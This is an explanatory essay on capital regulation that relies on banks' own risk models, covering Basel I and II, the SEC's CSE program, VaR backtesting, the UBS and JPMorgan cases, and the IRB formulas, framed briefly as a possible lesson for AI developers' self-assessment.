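# Supervision built on firms' own risk models: the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities program, Basel II, and the lessons for AI

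## Why bank regulators let banks measure their own risk

Between 1996 and 2008, financial regulators allowed large banks and securities firms to use their own risk models, which are statistical methods for estimating losses, to calculate how much capital the rules required. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The two main arrangements were Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, and the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program, a voluntary scheme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran from 2004 to 2008. By the end of September 2008, all five investment banks that the SEC directly supervised under the program had failed, found a buyer or become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve supervises.

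The SEC's chairman, Cox (2008), in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, put much of the blame on the firms' freedom to leave the program at will, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work." That can't be the full explanation, because many governments wrote Basel II into binding law. The harder question is whether a public authority can base a safety rule on the regulated firm's own measurements. The same question has come up again with rules under which AI developers assess the dangers of their own systems. Some of the bank regulators' reasons for delegating risk measurement to banks were good.

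### Capital, leverage and cash

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes, and its capital is the difference between the two totals. Because capital is a difference rather than money kept in a vault, Greenspan (1998), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called it an abstraction in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and securities, funded by $92 million of deposits and other borrowing and $8 million from its owners. Its capital is $8 million. If borrowers default and the bank loses $5 million, its assets fall to $95 million, its debts stay at $92 million, and $3 million of capital remains. The depositors have not yet lost anything, but if losses exceed $8 million, the bank will owe more than it owns.

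Leverage is total assets divided by capital. This bank started at 12.5 to 1, and the loss raised its leverage to almost 32 to 1. At 33 to 1, a fall of about 3% in asset values wipes out the capital. To get back to 12.5 to 1 with $3 million of capital, the bank would have to shrink to $37.5 million of assets. A $5 million loss would therefore lead it to cut another $57.5 million of assets by selling some and forgoing new business. *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites several studies that describe how such selling can push prices down and cause losses at other leveraged firms. The officials and market participants the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether that had happened in the crisis.

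A firm can also fail with its capital intact. Suppose the $92 million falls due tomorrow and the loans run for ten years. The bank owns more than it owes but still can't pay. It is short of liquidity, meaning cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash. Each kind of shortage worsens the other. Lenders who suspect that capital is thin withdraw their money, and a bank that sells assets in a hurry to repay them gets a lower price, which reduces its capital. The SEC set a liquidity requirement for the CSE groups alongside the capital ratio, while the Basel accords of the period set minimum requirements only for capital.

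Regulators set a minimum for bank capital because owners would otherwise tend to choose less than is good for everyone else. Owners keep the profits of good years, while limited liability caps their losses in bad ones. Insured depositors have little reason to ask for a safer bank.

### Basel I and its loopholes

In July 1988, central banks and supervisors from twelve countries agreed on the first common minimum for bank capital in the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now called Basel I. A bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100% and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. From the end of 1992, its capital had to be at least 8% of that total, and at least half of that capital had to be in the strictest form, shareholders' equity and published reserves.

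| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to governments of OECD (mostly rich) countries | 0% | none |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Mortgages on homes | 50% | $4 million |
| Loans to private companies | 100% | $8 million |

A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for $100 million of mortgages, however risky the borrowers were. The committee conceded that the risk weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks against using them to price loans.

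In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the committee and found that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not tell how much of the rise was due to the accord and how much to pressure from investors. They also concluded that banks had learnt over time to exploit the crude weights.

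The rule required capital equal to a flat 8% of a company loan, but by Greenspan's account, large banks themselves thought the capital needed ranged from less than 1% of the loan to well over 30%. The oldest way banks exploited this gap was to pick the riskier borrowers within a class. A bank could make fewer loans to companies with a BBB credit rating and more to companies rated BB, one grade lower and more likely to default. BB borrowers pay more interest. If they pay one percentage point more, $100 million of loans brings in an extra $1 million a year before losses, while the required capital stays at $8 million.

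Banks could profit more by moving safe loans off their balance sheets. Suppose a bank sells $100 million of loans to a shell company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors, and the bank promises to cover the first $3 million of losses. If losses will hardly ever exceed $3 million, the bank still carries nearly all of the risk. Yet its capital requirement drops from $8 million to $3 million, because the US version of the rules required a dollar of capital for each dollar of such a promise. Jackson and colleagues describe a further step, in which the shell company made the loans itself. The bank's promise then counted as an ordinary guarantee, which required capital of only 8% of the amount promised, or $240,000.

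Banks could also reduce their capital requirements by shortening maturities. A promise to lend a company $100 million on demand needed $4 million of capital if it ran for more than a year, and none if it ran for a year or less. Similarly, the risk weight on loans to banks outside the OECD rose from 20% to 100% when the maturity exceeded one year. Jackson and colleagues found that lending to non-OECD countries was more heavily short-term than lending to OECD countries with the same rating.

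In March 1998 the ten largest US bank groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Not all of that was gaming, since selling loans can also be a cheaper way to raise money. It is much less clear whether Basel I made banks riskier overall. Jackson and colleagues found two studies of this question and put little trust in either. Both inferred risk from share prices and did not properly control for other influences.

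Greenspan thought the practice worked as a safety valve where the 8% capital requirement was far too high for a safe loan and would otherwise have driven banks out of that business. But he worried about the loans that banks kept. If a bank moves out every loan that needs less than 8%, only the loans that need more are left, and outsiders can learn very little from its reported ratio. A bank whose own analysis called for 15% could hold 12% and pass as well capitalised.

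### The argument for using the banks' own numbers

The argument for delegation starts with banks' better information about their own risks. A large bank has its borrowers' payment records and the terms of every contract, and its staff work with both every day. An official who writes a table of risk weights for a whole industry has none of this.

Large banks had also already built tools to measure their own risk. Greenspan described how they estimated the range of possible losses on each position and then assigned capital to it. For loans, that capital was often enough to cover 99.9% or more of the range. The banks used these estimates to price and manage risk, which gave the estimates much of their credibility, because a bank that misjudges the risk of its loans will misprice them and lose money. Using the same estimates to set the legal capital requirement weakens that credibility, because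 it gives the bank a reason to prefer low estimates.

If the capital requirement follows the risk of each loan, two tricks that worked under Basel I no longer help a bank. It gains nothing by swapping BBB borrowers for BB ones, because the riskier loans raise its requirement. It also doesn't need to move safe loans into a shell company, because the requirement for them is already low.

The case for letting banks measure their own risk also depends on supervisors being able to check the risk models. Greenspan wanted "highly trained and motivated supervisory personnel" to have the industry's best analytical tools, and he argued that supervisors should use their judgment alongside any formula.

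He thought it was too early to rely on risk models for a whole bank. That same day, two Federal Reserve economists, David Jones and John Mingo, had presented a paper listing their doubts about the reliability of the risk models then in use for loans. In June 1999 the Basel Committee proposed letting "some sophisticated banks" use their internal credit ratings, but left risk models of whole loan portfolios for a later stage. Its fuller proposal of January 2001, *The New Basel Capital Accord*, would let banks choose from a range of methods instead of using the single set of weights.

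### What a lower estimate is worth

Bankers generally regard shareholders' money as much more expensive than borrowed money, so, as Jackson and colleagues put it, they treat a capital requirement above the level they would choose as a kind of tax. Under fixed risk weights, a bank avoids this tax by changing its assets, but a bank whose own estimates set the weights can also avoid it by changing those estimates.

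Suppose a bank has $10 billion of company loans. At a risk weight of 100%, it needs $800 million of capital. If its risk model produces an average weight of 80%, it needs only $640 million, and the remaining $160 million can support another $2.5 billion of similar loans. The bank can arrive at the lower weight without lying, because someone has to decide how many years of data to use and which statistical method to apply, and several answers may be defensible.

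Colliard (2015) later analysed the problem formally in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*. In his setting, the bank knows which risk model fits its loans, but the regulator sees only the one the bank reports. If the capital requirement responds strongly to the report and the bank loses little by misreporting, it gains by reporting an optimistic model. One remedy is to penalise a bank whose losses would have been very unlikely under its reported model. This works as long as the bank survives the losses. If a cautious and an optimistic model agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters, the regulator learns which was right only after the bank has gone bankrupt and can no longer be penalised. Without penalties, the best rule Colliard finds makes requirements less responsive to the bank's own estimate, which gives up part of what delegation was supposed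 to achieve.

Backtesting (comparing past predictions with what then happened) is especially slow to expose a bad risk model for loans, because these models usually look a year ahead and data on defaults are scarce. Colliard proposes a way to tell honest error from deliberate choice. If banks choose optimistic risk models on purpose, more of them should do so when requirements tighten or demand for loans rises, whereas neither change should affect how many banks make honest mistakes.

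How strongly the incentive operates is an empirical question. A bank with profitable years ahead of it has a lot to lose by failing, which may weaken the incentive. The average large bank in 1996 held well over the 8% minimum, but it could still benefit from a lower requirement. Jackson and colleagues point out that banks above the minimum want a cushion, so that a bad year does not end with the supervisor telling them to issue new shares. A lower risk estimate reduces the requirement and so widens the cushion without new capital.

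### The warnings of 2001

When the committee asked for comments on its 2001 proposal, seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, sent a severe critique on 31 May, whose introduction ended with "Reconsider before it is too late." In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) welcomed capital ratios that followed risk more closely, but they worried most about letting banks calculate those ratios with their own risk models.

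Their central objection was that the risk models treated market risk like the weather, which a forecast cannot change. In a market, people who act on a forecast affect the outcome. In calm times their actions roughly cancel out. In a crisis, firms with similar risk models see the same rise in risk and sell the same assets, which drives prices down and sets off more selling. The authors' example was October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as investors who had all borrowed yen to buy dollar assets tried to get out together. This shows that crowding is dangerous, but no capital rule had pushed those investors into the same bet. The authors relied on simulations for the stronger claim that regulation through risk models could itself bring on a crash. In the simulations, the bolder firms that would normally buy in a falling market could not, because they had reached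 their regulatory limits.

They expected the business cycle to make matters worse. Measured risk is low in a boom, so banks would need the least capital just before a downturn, and would then have to cut lending when the cuts would hurt the economy most.

They also criticised the use of Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should stay within, with a set probability, over a set period. VaR does not measure how large losses beyond that point could be. The most that a portfolio with a VaR of $1 million could lose might be $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could therefore legally lower its capital requirement by using options to shift its risk beyond the VaR threshold. Common methods of estimating VaR also gave very different answers, and the critics found none that was clearly best. They raised this as a problem of accuracy, but it also affects incentives, since a bank with several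 respectable methods to choose from can take the one with the lowest result.

*The New Basel Capital Accord; The Devil is in the (Calibration) Details*, a formal analysis of the same proposal, pointed to a different danger, that credit risk would collect in the institutions least able to measure and manage it. Danielsson (2003) found risk-sensitive capital appealing in principle but thought that Basel II might increase financial risk for individual banks and for the system.

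Few of the objections in the 2001 response depend on banks deliberately understating their risk. The response did, however, cast doubt on the premise that supervisors could check banks' work. Banks had hired teams of well-trained statisticians, and risk models for loans were far more complex than those for trading. The response said that supervisors in large, rich countries might manage to train people who could evaluate these models, but those in poorer countries probably could not.

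## Value-at-Risk models for trading losses, from the 1996 rule to JPMorgan's 2012 loss

By 2001, when the critics objected to Basel II, large banks had already spent more than three years calculating their own capital requirements for trading. The Basle Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) had allowed this for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Trading should have been the area where supervisors could most safely rely on banks' own measurements, because a bank revalues its trading positions every day and can backtest its risk model about 250 times a year, which it can't do for loans. Trading portfolios also grew from 2.5% of US banks' assets in the early 1990s to 5% in the early 2000s and about 10% in 2017, according to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022).

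### How a bank calculates VaR

The simplest method, historical simulation, uses almost no theory. A bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of some past period, given that day's price moves. UBS, a large Swiss bank, said in its 2007 annual report that it used five years of price moves, or about 1,250 trading days. To get a one-day VaR at 99%, the bank sorts the 1,250 results, sets aside the worst 1% (about twelve days) and takes the next-largest loss. If that loss is $32 million, the bank would expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

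For a ten-day VaR, the bank can repeat the calculation with ten-day price moves, or it can multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The second method is correct if each day's move is independent of the last. It turns a one-day VaR of $32 million into a ten-day VaR of about $100 million. Other methods use a formula or random draws instead of the list of past days, but they also rely on past data to estimate how much prices move and how closely they move together.

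The result depends heavily on which days fall inside the window. The size of the losses on the twelve worst days does not affect it, which is the flaw the critics had pointed out in 2001.

VaR mostly misses defaults for the same reason. Suppose a bank holds a $100 million bond with a 1 in 500 chance of defaulting in the next ten days. A 99% VaR leaves out the worst 1 in 100 outcomes, and the default falls within that 1%, so the bond may add almost nothing to VaR. If the bank buys a hundred such bonds that would all default together, it can lose a hundred times as much, but the chance of default still adds almost nothing to VaR. Historical simulation also misses the risk unless its window includes a default.

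A ten-day horizon also assumes that the bank can sell or hedge its positions within ten days. The past prices come from days when there were buyers. If the buyers disappear, the bank has to keep its positions, and losses can build up for months.

### The 1996 rule

The amendment let banks calculate capital for market risk with either a standard method or their own risk models. A bank that used its own models needed its supervisor's approval. It had to calculate a ten-day VaR at 99% confidence every day, using at least a year of data, and its risk-control staff had to be independent of its traders. It also had to use the models in its own daily risk management, which was meant to discourage it from understating its risks.

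The US version of the rule, published in the Federal Register (1996), required a bank to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average VaR over the past 60 days, whichever was greater. A bank with a steady VaR of $100 million therefore needed $300 million. The averaging made the requirement slow to respond. If this bank doubled all its positions overnight, its VaR would jump to $200 million, but the 60-day average would rise only to about $101.7 million and the requirement to $305 million. The requirement would take nearly three months to reach $600 million.

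Many banks objected to the multiplier of three, and some argued that their risk models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basle Committee replied that a daily VaR was a valuable starting point, but that capital had to cover losses that accumulate over a long stretch of bad markets. That is a good reason to have a multiplier, but it doesn't explain why it should be three.

The Basle Committee (1996) tried both methods on the portfolios of several major banks and reported in December 1996 that the banks' own risk models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standard method, even with the multiplier. The Committee was content with this because the models properly accounted for diversification and the lower requirement would encourage banks to build good ones. But a low VaR would reduce a bank's requirement whether it came from real diversification or from a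 mistake.

The committee also knew about the problem with defaults. Its *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* dealt separately with specific risk, the risk that one company's bond or share falls for reasons of its own. A bank whose risk model did not adequately capture defaults and other sudden events had to apply the equivalent of a multiplier of four to that part of its VaR. This helps if VaR is somewhat too low, but it adds very little capital if the model estimates the risk as close to zero.

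### What happens when losses exceed VaR

The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tied the multiplier to the risk model's past accuracy. The bank counted its breaches, the days out of the last 250 trading days on which its trading loss exceeded its one-day 99% VaR. A perfectly accurate model should produce two or three. The table shows how the number of breaches affected a bank with an average ten-day VaR of $100 million.

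| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million |

The zones reflect the difficulty of telling an accurate risk model from an inaccurate one with only 250 days of data. If breaches are independent of each other, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year. A bank whose supposed 99% VaR really covers only 98% of days has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A supervisor who penalizes small numbers of breaches more heavily will also punish more banks whose models are accurate.

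The penalty is also too small to deter a large understatement. Suppose the correct VaR is $100 million and a bank reports $70 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will lose more than its reported VaR on about 5% of days, or 13 days a year. That puts it in the red zone and raises its multiplier from three to four. Its capital requirement is then $280 million, still less than the $300 million it would need if it reported honestly. In general, the full penalty raises the requirement by a third, so a bank that understates its VaR by more than a quarter still ends up with a lower requirement than an honest bank. A bank that understates its VaR by just 10% has a slightly better than even chance of staying in the green zone and lowering its requirement by $30 million.

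The supervisor is supposed to stop a bank from doing this. In the red zone, supervisors were to presume that the risk model was flawed, and they could withdraw permission to use it. So the formula deters large understatements only to the extent that banks expect supervisors to act on the count.

A more serious weakness is that breaches can come too late to warn of danger. A bank can hold a dangerous position for years without a breach if the danger lies in a rare event, and by the time the breaches occur, it has already lost the money. It must then hold up to a third more capital, just when it has less and investors are least willing to supply more. Colliard argues that penalties for optimistic loan models work only if the bank survives its losses, and the same is true here. The rule also treats a breach of $1 million the same as a breach of $1 billion.

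### UBS and the safest mortgage securities

Most of UBS's losses came from securities that almost everyone considered safe. Banks packaged US home loans into securities, and then packaged many of those securities again into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO divides its income into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer, called super senior, loses money only after all the layers below it are wiped out. Super senior layers were rated AAA, the highest credit rating, but paid so little interest that outside investors didn't much want them.

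UBS kept its super senior CDOs. It funded all its businesses on the same favourable internal terms, whatever they did with the money, so its CDO traders could borrow cheaply from the group and earn a small margin on a very large amount. By the start of the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of these CDOs. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a public report by UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, put the bank's total write-downs in 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion. About $21.7 billion of that came from super senior CDOs.

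These holdings added little to VaR for two reasons. The first was the choice of data. UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders explained that the AAA rating determined which price history the risk model used for a security, and that AAA securities had barely moved in price over the previous five years. The model therefore treated a AAA layer of a CDO much like other AAA debt. But a AAA company bond usually deteriorates gradually, whereas the layers protecting a super senior CDO can be wiped out quickly in a falling market, because the underlying mortgages all go bad for the same reason.

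The second reason was how UBS counted hedges. On some of the securities, it bought protection that covered losses only up to 2 to 4% of the position's value, then treated the position as fully hedged. If a $1 billion position with 3% protection lost 40% of its value, the protection would pay $30 million and the bank would lose $370 million. Before the crisis, the overall figures that went to UBS's senior managers left out anything the bank considered fully hedged, so this position would not have appeared in them. The commission found that the super senior positions "disappeared from the radar screen."

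The capital requirement was correspondingly small. At the end of 2006, UBS, which ran one of the world's largest trading operations, reported market-risk positions equivalent to CHF 19.9 billion of risk-weighted assets. At 8%, that required about CHF 1.6 billion of capital. UBS's later write-downs on super senior CDOs alone were more than ten times that. The group as a whole had total assets of CHF 2,346 billion and risk-weighted assets of CHF 342 billion. Total assets are a crude measure, partly because the way Swiss banks then counted derivatives inflated them, but a gap that size warranted questions.

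Backtesting gave UBS little warning. The bank had no breaches from 1999 to the middle of 2007. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 20, so backtesting suggested that UBS was, if anything, too cautious. It then had 29 breaches in the five months from the end of July 2007. Supervisors raised its multiplier. An increase from three to four would have required about CHF 0.5 billion more capital at UBS's average 2007 VaR of CHF 535 million. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reported that the write-downs had already reached $18.7 billion by 31 December.

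As the new price data entered the five-year window, VaR on the same positions rose. At the end of 2007, the old mortgage positions added about CHF 260 million to the investment bank's VaR. UBS calculated that this figure would have more than tripled once the window included the rest of November and December. The increase didn't appear in the published figures because UBS had by then moved those positions out of VaR, arguing that a ten-day measure made no sense for securities that no one was buying. UBS was right about that, but the argument would have been equally valid in 2006, when moving the positions out of VaR would have raised the bank's capital requirement.

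UBS does not seem to have lied about any of this. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken ruinous risks for their bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The commission had reason to prefer an innocent explanation, because it supervised UBS and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too. It also based its inquiry partly on the bank's own. But UBS's traders and managers probably did not expect a collapse, because the traders were adding to their super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007 and the managers considered asking for higher limits.

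The commission found many missed chances. Internal auditors had pointed out that CDO layers could lose their value suddenly, but no one seems to have followed up. In early 2007, UBS's own analysts were asking whether models could value subprime mortgage securities properly, though they did not expect AAA securities to lose value. The bank had also discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic in its stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises. The commission thought a simple limit on the amount of these securities would have made up for the weakness of VaR, but most of UBS's business lines had no such limit.

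The GAO reported that many other firms had also applied risk models in ways that greatly underestimated some of their exposures. Some relied on short stretches of data from calm years. For new products with no price history, firms used data from older securities that seemed similar, as UBS did when it relied on the rating. Firms have to make that kind of substitution whenever a product is new, and a bad one is hard to spot until the new product behaves differently from the old. Backtesting can't reveal the problem before then, because the bank's actual results are as calm as the data in its model.

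### JPMorgan's replacement risk model

The case of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, raises more doubt about motives. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank did not need for lending. The office also had a small team in London that traded credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. Other traders called one member of the team the London Whale because its positions were large enough to move prices. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the team's portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

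In January 2012, the office's VaR rose above its internal limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the bank's limit to $140 million for a few weeks instead of cutting positions, the usual response, because they expected a new risk model to give a lower figure. The new model came into use at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million without the sale of any positions. That left the traders well under the limit, and they kept buying.

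The limit was only part of the reason for the change. The office had started work on the new risk model in 2011, and its staff thought the old one overstated their risk. But the bank built and approved the new model poorly, as JPMorgan's own task force detailed in its final report of January 2013. The model's designer worked for the office whose risk it measured and had never built a VaR model before. A separate review group at the bank approved the model after only limited backtesting, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure over the limit. The reviewers knew that the calculation relied on someone copying data by hand between a series of spreadsheets. They asked the office to automate this, but it never did.

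One of the errors that came out later halved every measured change in a rate. The designer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The task force thought the error had probably halved the estimate of volatility and lowered VaR.

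In May, JPMorgan returned to the old risk model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million published in April to $129 million. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank described the office's judgment and execution that quarter as poor, and said that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. The Senate subcommittee was harsher, saying that the bank had changed its measurements to get around its limits. It also criticised the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for failing to look into the repeated limit breaches or the sudden halving of VaR.

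The old risk model would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss either, so the spreadsheet alone does not explain it. JPMorgan's published VaR was a one-day figure at 95% confidence. Assuming a bell curve, the old model's $132 million is equivalent to about $590 million over ten days at 99%, less than a tenth of the eventual loss. The team had become such a large part of its market that it could not exit its positions in ten days, or even ten weeks, without moving prices against itself. But the old VaR could have kept the limit binding in February and March, when the team was still adding to its positions.

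The bank also had a better measure, which regulators introduced after the crisis to cover defaults and other losses over a full year. In early 2012 it put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office wrote that the figures looked like "garbage." The actual loss was almost exactly that large. The match was partly luck, since the measure estimates the loss in a very bad year and doesn't predict the actual one, but the bank should at least have looked into a figure that large.

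JPMorgan easily survived the loss, with a profit of about $21 billion for the year. It had a risk limit, an independent review group, a second risk measure and a resident supervisor. No one stopped the trades, even though each of these safeguards gave someone a reason to do so in January and February 2012.

### Do banks usually overstate or understate VaR?

Two disasters don't show how banks behave in general, and studies of many banks seem at first to contradict each other. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) compared daily VaR estimates with trading results at six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. At most of the banks, losses exceeded VaR less often than the 99% standard implied, so these banks were holding more capital than an accurate VaR would have required. The breaches came close together, many of them in the market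 turmoil of late 1998, and some were large. A simple statistical forecast based only on a bank's past trading results did about as well as the bank's elaborate risk model, with a lower average VaR.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, found that a bank's VaR becomes less reliable when the bank is short of capital. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that a bank had three times as many breaches in the quarter after its equity capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain. Begley and colleagues concluded that banks understate their risk to lower their capital requirements and look safer to investors.

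Both findings can be true, since one is about the average level of VaR and the other about how it changes. A bank may report $140 million in good times when $100 million would be accurate. It has to hold more capital, but it avoids breaches and questions from its supervisor. If its capital then runs short, it can cut the figure to $90 million. The bank's average VaR over several years looks cautious, but its VaR is too low in the one year when someone might need to rely on it. Berkowitz and O'Brien also studied a fairly short period in which large US banks were profitable and well capitalised, so few banks in their sample had much reason to understate VaR.

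The way banks measure profits can make VaR look more cautious than it is. Trading results often include fees, commissions and interest as well as gains and losses on positions. If a bank has a VaR of $32 million and earns $5 million a day in fees, its positions have to lose more than $37 million before it records a breach. This other income probably explains some of the apparent caution in the early data, and it can also lower the supervisor's count of breaches.

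An unintentional lag in VaR estimates could also explain part of the pattern that Begley and colleagues found. A bank that has just lost money has less capital, and markets that have just caused losses tend to stay volatile. If the bank calculates VaR from several years of mostly calm data, its estimate will rise too slowly and breaches will accumulate. UBS had 29 breaches for this reason. The lag also makes VaR too high when markets have calmed down but the data still include an old crisis.

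Delay can't so easily explain how banks design their risk models, because rough markets don't determine a bank's choice of simulation method. For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected by hand the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data that each bank used. All three systematically affected the risk that banks reported, and banks with little equity capital tended to use less conservative methods. Sizova separately found evidence of under-reporting in a larger dataset than Begley and colleagues had. But a weak bank may also end up with a worse model because it has less money to spend on one. A supervisor looking at a single approved method with a respectable argument behind it usually can't tell whether the bank chose it to report less risk or lacked the money for a better one.

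## Basel II's internal ratings for loans and the approval of Northern Rock

Basel II, which the Basel Committee issued in June 2004, let banks use their own estimates to help set capital requirements for loans, although loans are much harder to backtest than trading positions. The committee kept more control over loans than it had over trading. A bank's own risk model produced the whole VaR figure for its trading positions, but for loans the bank supplied a few estimates about each borrower, and the committee's formula turned them into a capital requirement.

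The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006), the complete text of the accord, has three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital requirement, which remains 8% of risk-weighted assets, and adds a charge for operational risks such as fraud and failed computer systems. Under Pillar 2, supervisors look for risks that the minimum doesn't cover and can demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires public disclosure, which is meant to let investors judge a bank's capital for themselves.

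For loans, Pillar 1 let a bank use either a revised table of fixed risk weights or, if its supervisor agreed, the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which the bank's own estimates of default and loss determined the capital required.

### From a rating to a capital requirement

An IRB bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates a probability of default (PD) for each grade, the share of borrowers that default in an average year. Exposure at default (EAD) is what the borrower will owe when it defaults, which can be more than it owes today if it still has a credit line to draw on. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank won't get back. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. For a loan with an EAD of $100 million, a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the expected loss is $450,000 a year.

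The foundation version of IRB trusted banks with only one of these estimates, while the advanced version trusted them with all three.

| Input | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | Bank | Bank |
| Loss given default (LGD) | Supervisory rule | Bank |
| Exposure at default (EAD) | Supervisory rule | Bank |
| Maturity in years (M) | Usually fixed at 2.5 | Taken from the loan |
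| Link between borrowers and the economy (R) | Committee's formula | Committee's formula |

Loans to households, including mortgages, had no foundation version, so a bank that wanted to use IRB for its mortgages had to estimate PD, LGD and EAD itself.

Banks are supposed to cover expected losses from the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Capital is for years when losses are much worse than that, and the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how the committee estimated those larger losses. A company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the state of the economy, which affects every borrower, and partly on the company's own luck. In a portfolio of many small loans the luck cancels out, so only the economy can cause a large loss. The formula therefore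 estimates how many borrowers would default in an economic shock so severe that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years, which corresponds to a 99.9% confidence level.

If D is the share of borrowers that default in that terrible year, the capital requirement K, as a fraction of the exposure, is:

K = LGD × (D − PD) × A

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N converts a point on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it, and G does the reverse. So G(PD) is the point below which a borrower defaults, and G(0.999), about 3.09, is the size of the common shock. The committee subtracts PD from D because provisions should already cover the average year's losses.

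R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The committee estimated it from supervisors' default records, which suggested that risky companies fail more often for reasons of their own. R therefore falls from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest:

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

(This omits a divisor that is practically equal to 1, and a reduction of up to 0.04 for companies with annual sales below €50 million.)

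A is an adjustment for maturity, since a company has more time to deteriorate during a longer loan:

A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Multiplying K by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, gives the risk weight, and multiplying that by EAD gives the risk-weighted assets.

### What halving an estimate saves

The table shows the calculation for a $100 million loan to a large company, using two estimates of PD. The loan has an LGD of 45% and 2.5 years to run.

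| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Share defaulting in the terrible year (D) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss beyond the expected loss, LGD × (D − PD) | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment (A) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement (K) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital for the loan | $7.39 million | $5.57 million |
| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

Basel I would have required $8 million in both cases. Under IRB, a bank that halves its estimate of PD needs about a quarter less capital, a saving of roughly $180 million on $10 billion of similar loans. The saving is less than half because defaults in the terrible year fall proportionally less than average defaults, and because the formula treats safer companies as more tied to the economy and more exposed to a slow decline.

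The formula gives no such protection against a low LGD. The capital requirement is proportional to LGD, so a bank that halves its LGD estimate halves the requirement. If the bank lowers PD from 1% to 0.5% and LGD from 45% to 35%, the risk weight drops from 92% to 54%.

Banks also had the least data for estimating LGD. The estimate has to reflect losses in a downturn, when collateral sells for less, and a bank may have good records from only one or two downturns. The committee considered writing a function to convert average LGDs into downturn LGDs, like the one it had written for PD, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too fast for a single function. It left the adjustment to the banks, subject to supervisors' standards.

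The committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to leave room for errors in banks' estimates. Leaving the maturity adjustment aside, a bank that reports a PD of 0.5% when the true figure is 1% would, on the formula's assumptions, exhaust the resulting capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000. The margin may be less comfortable than it looks, because this calculation allows only for errors in PD. It assumes that the bell curve and R are right, and no one has a thousand years of data to check either.

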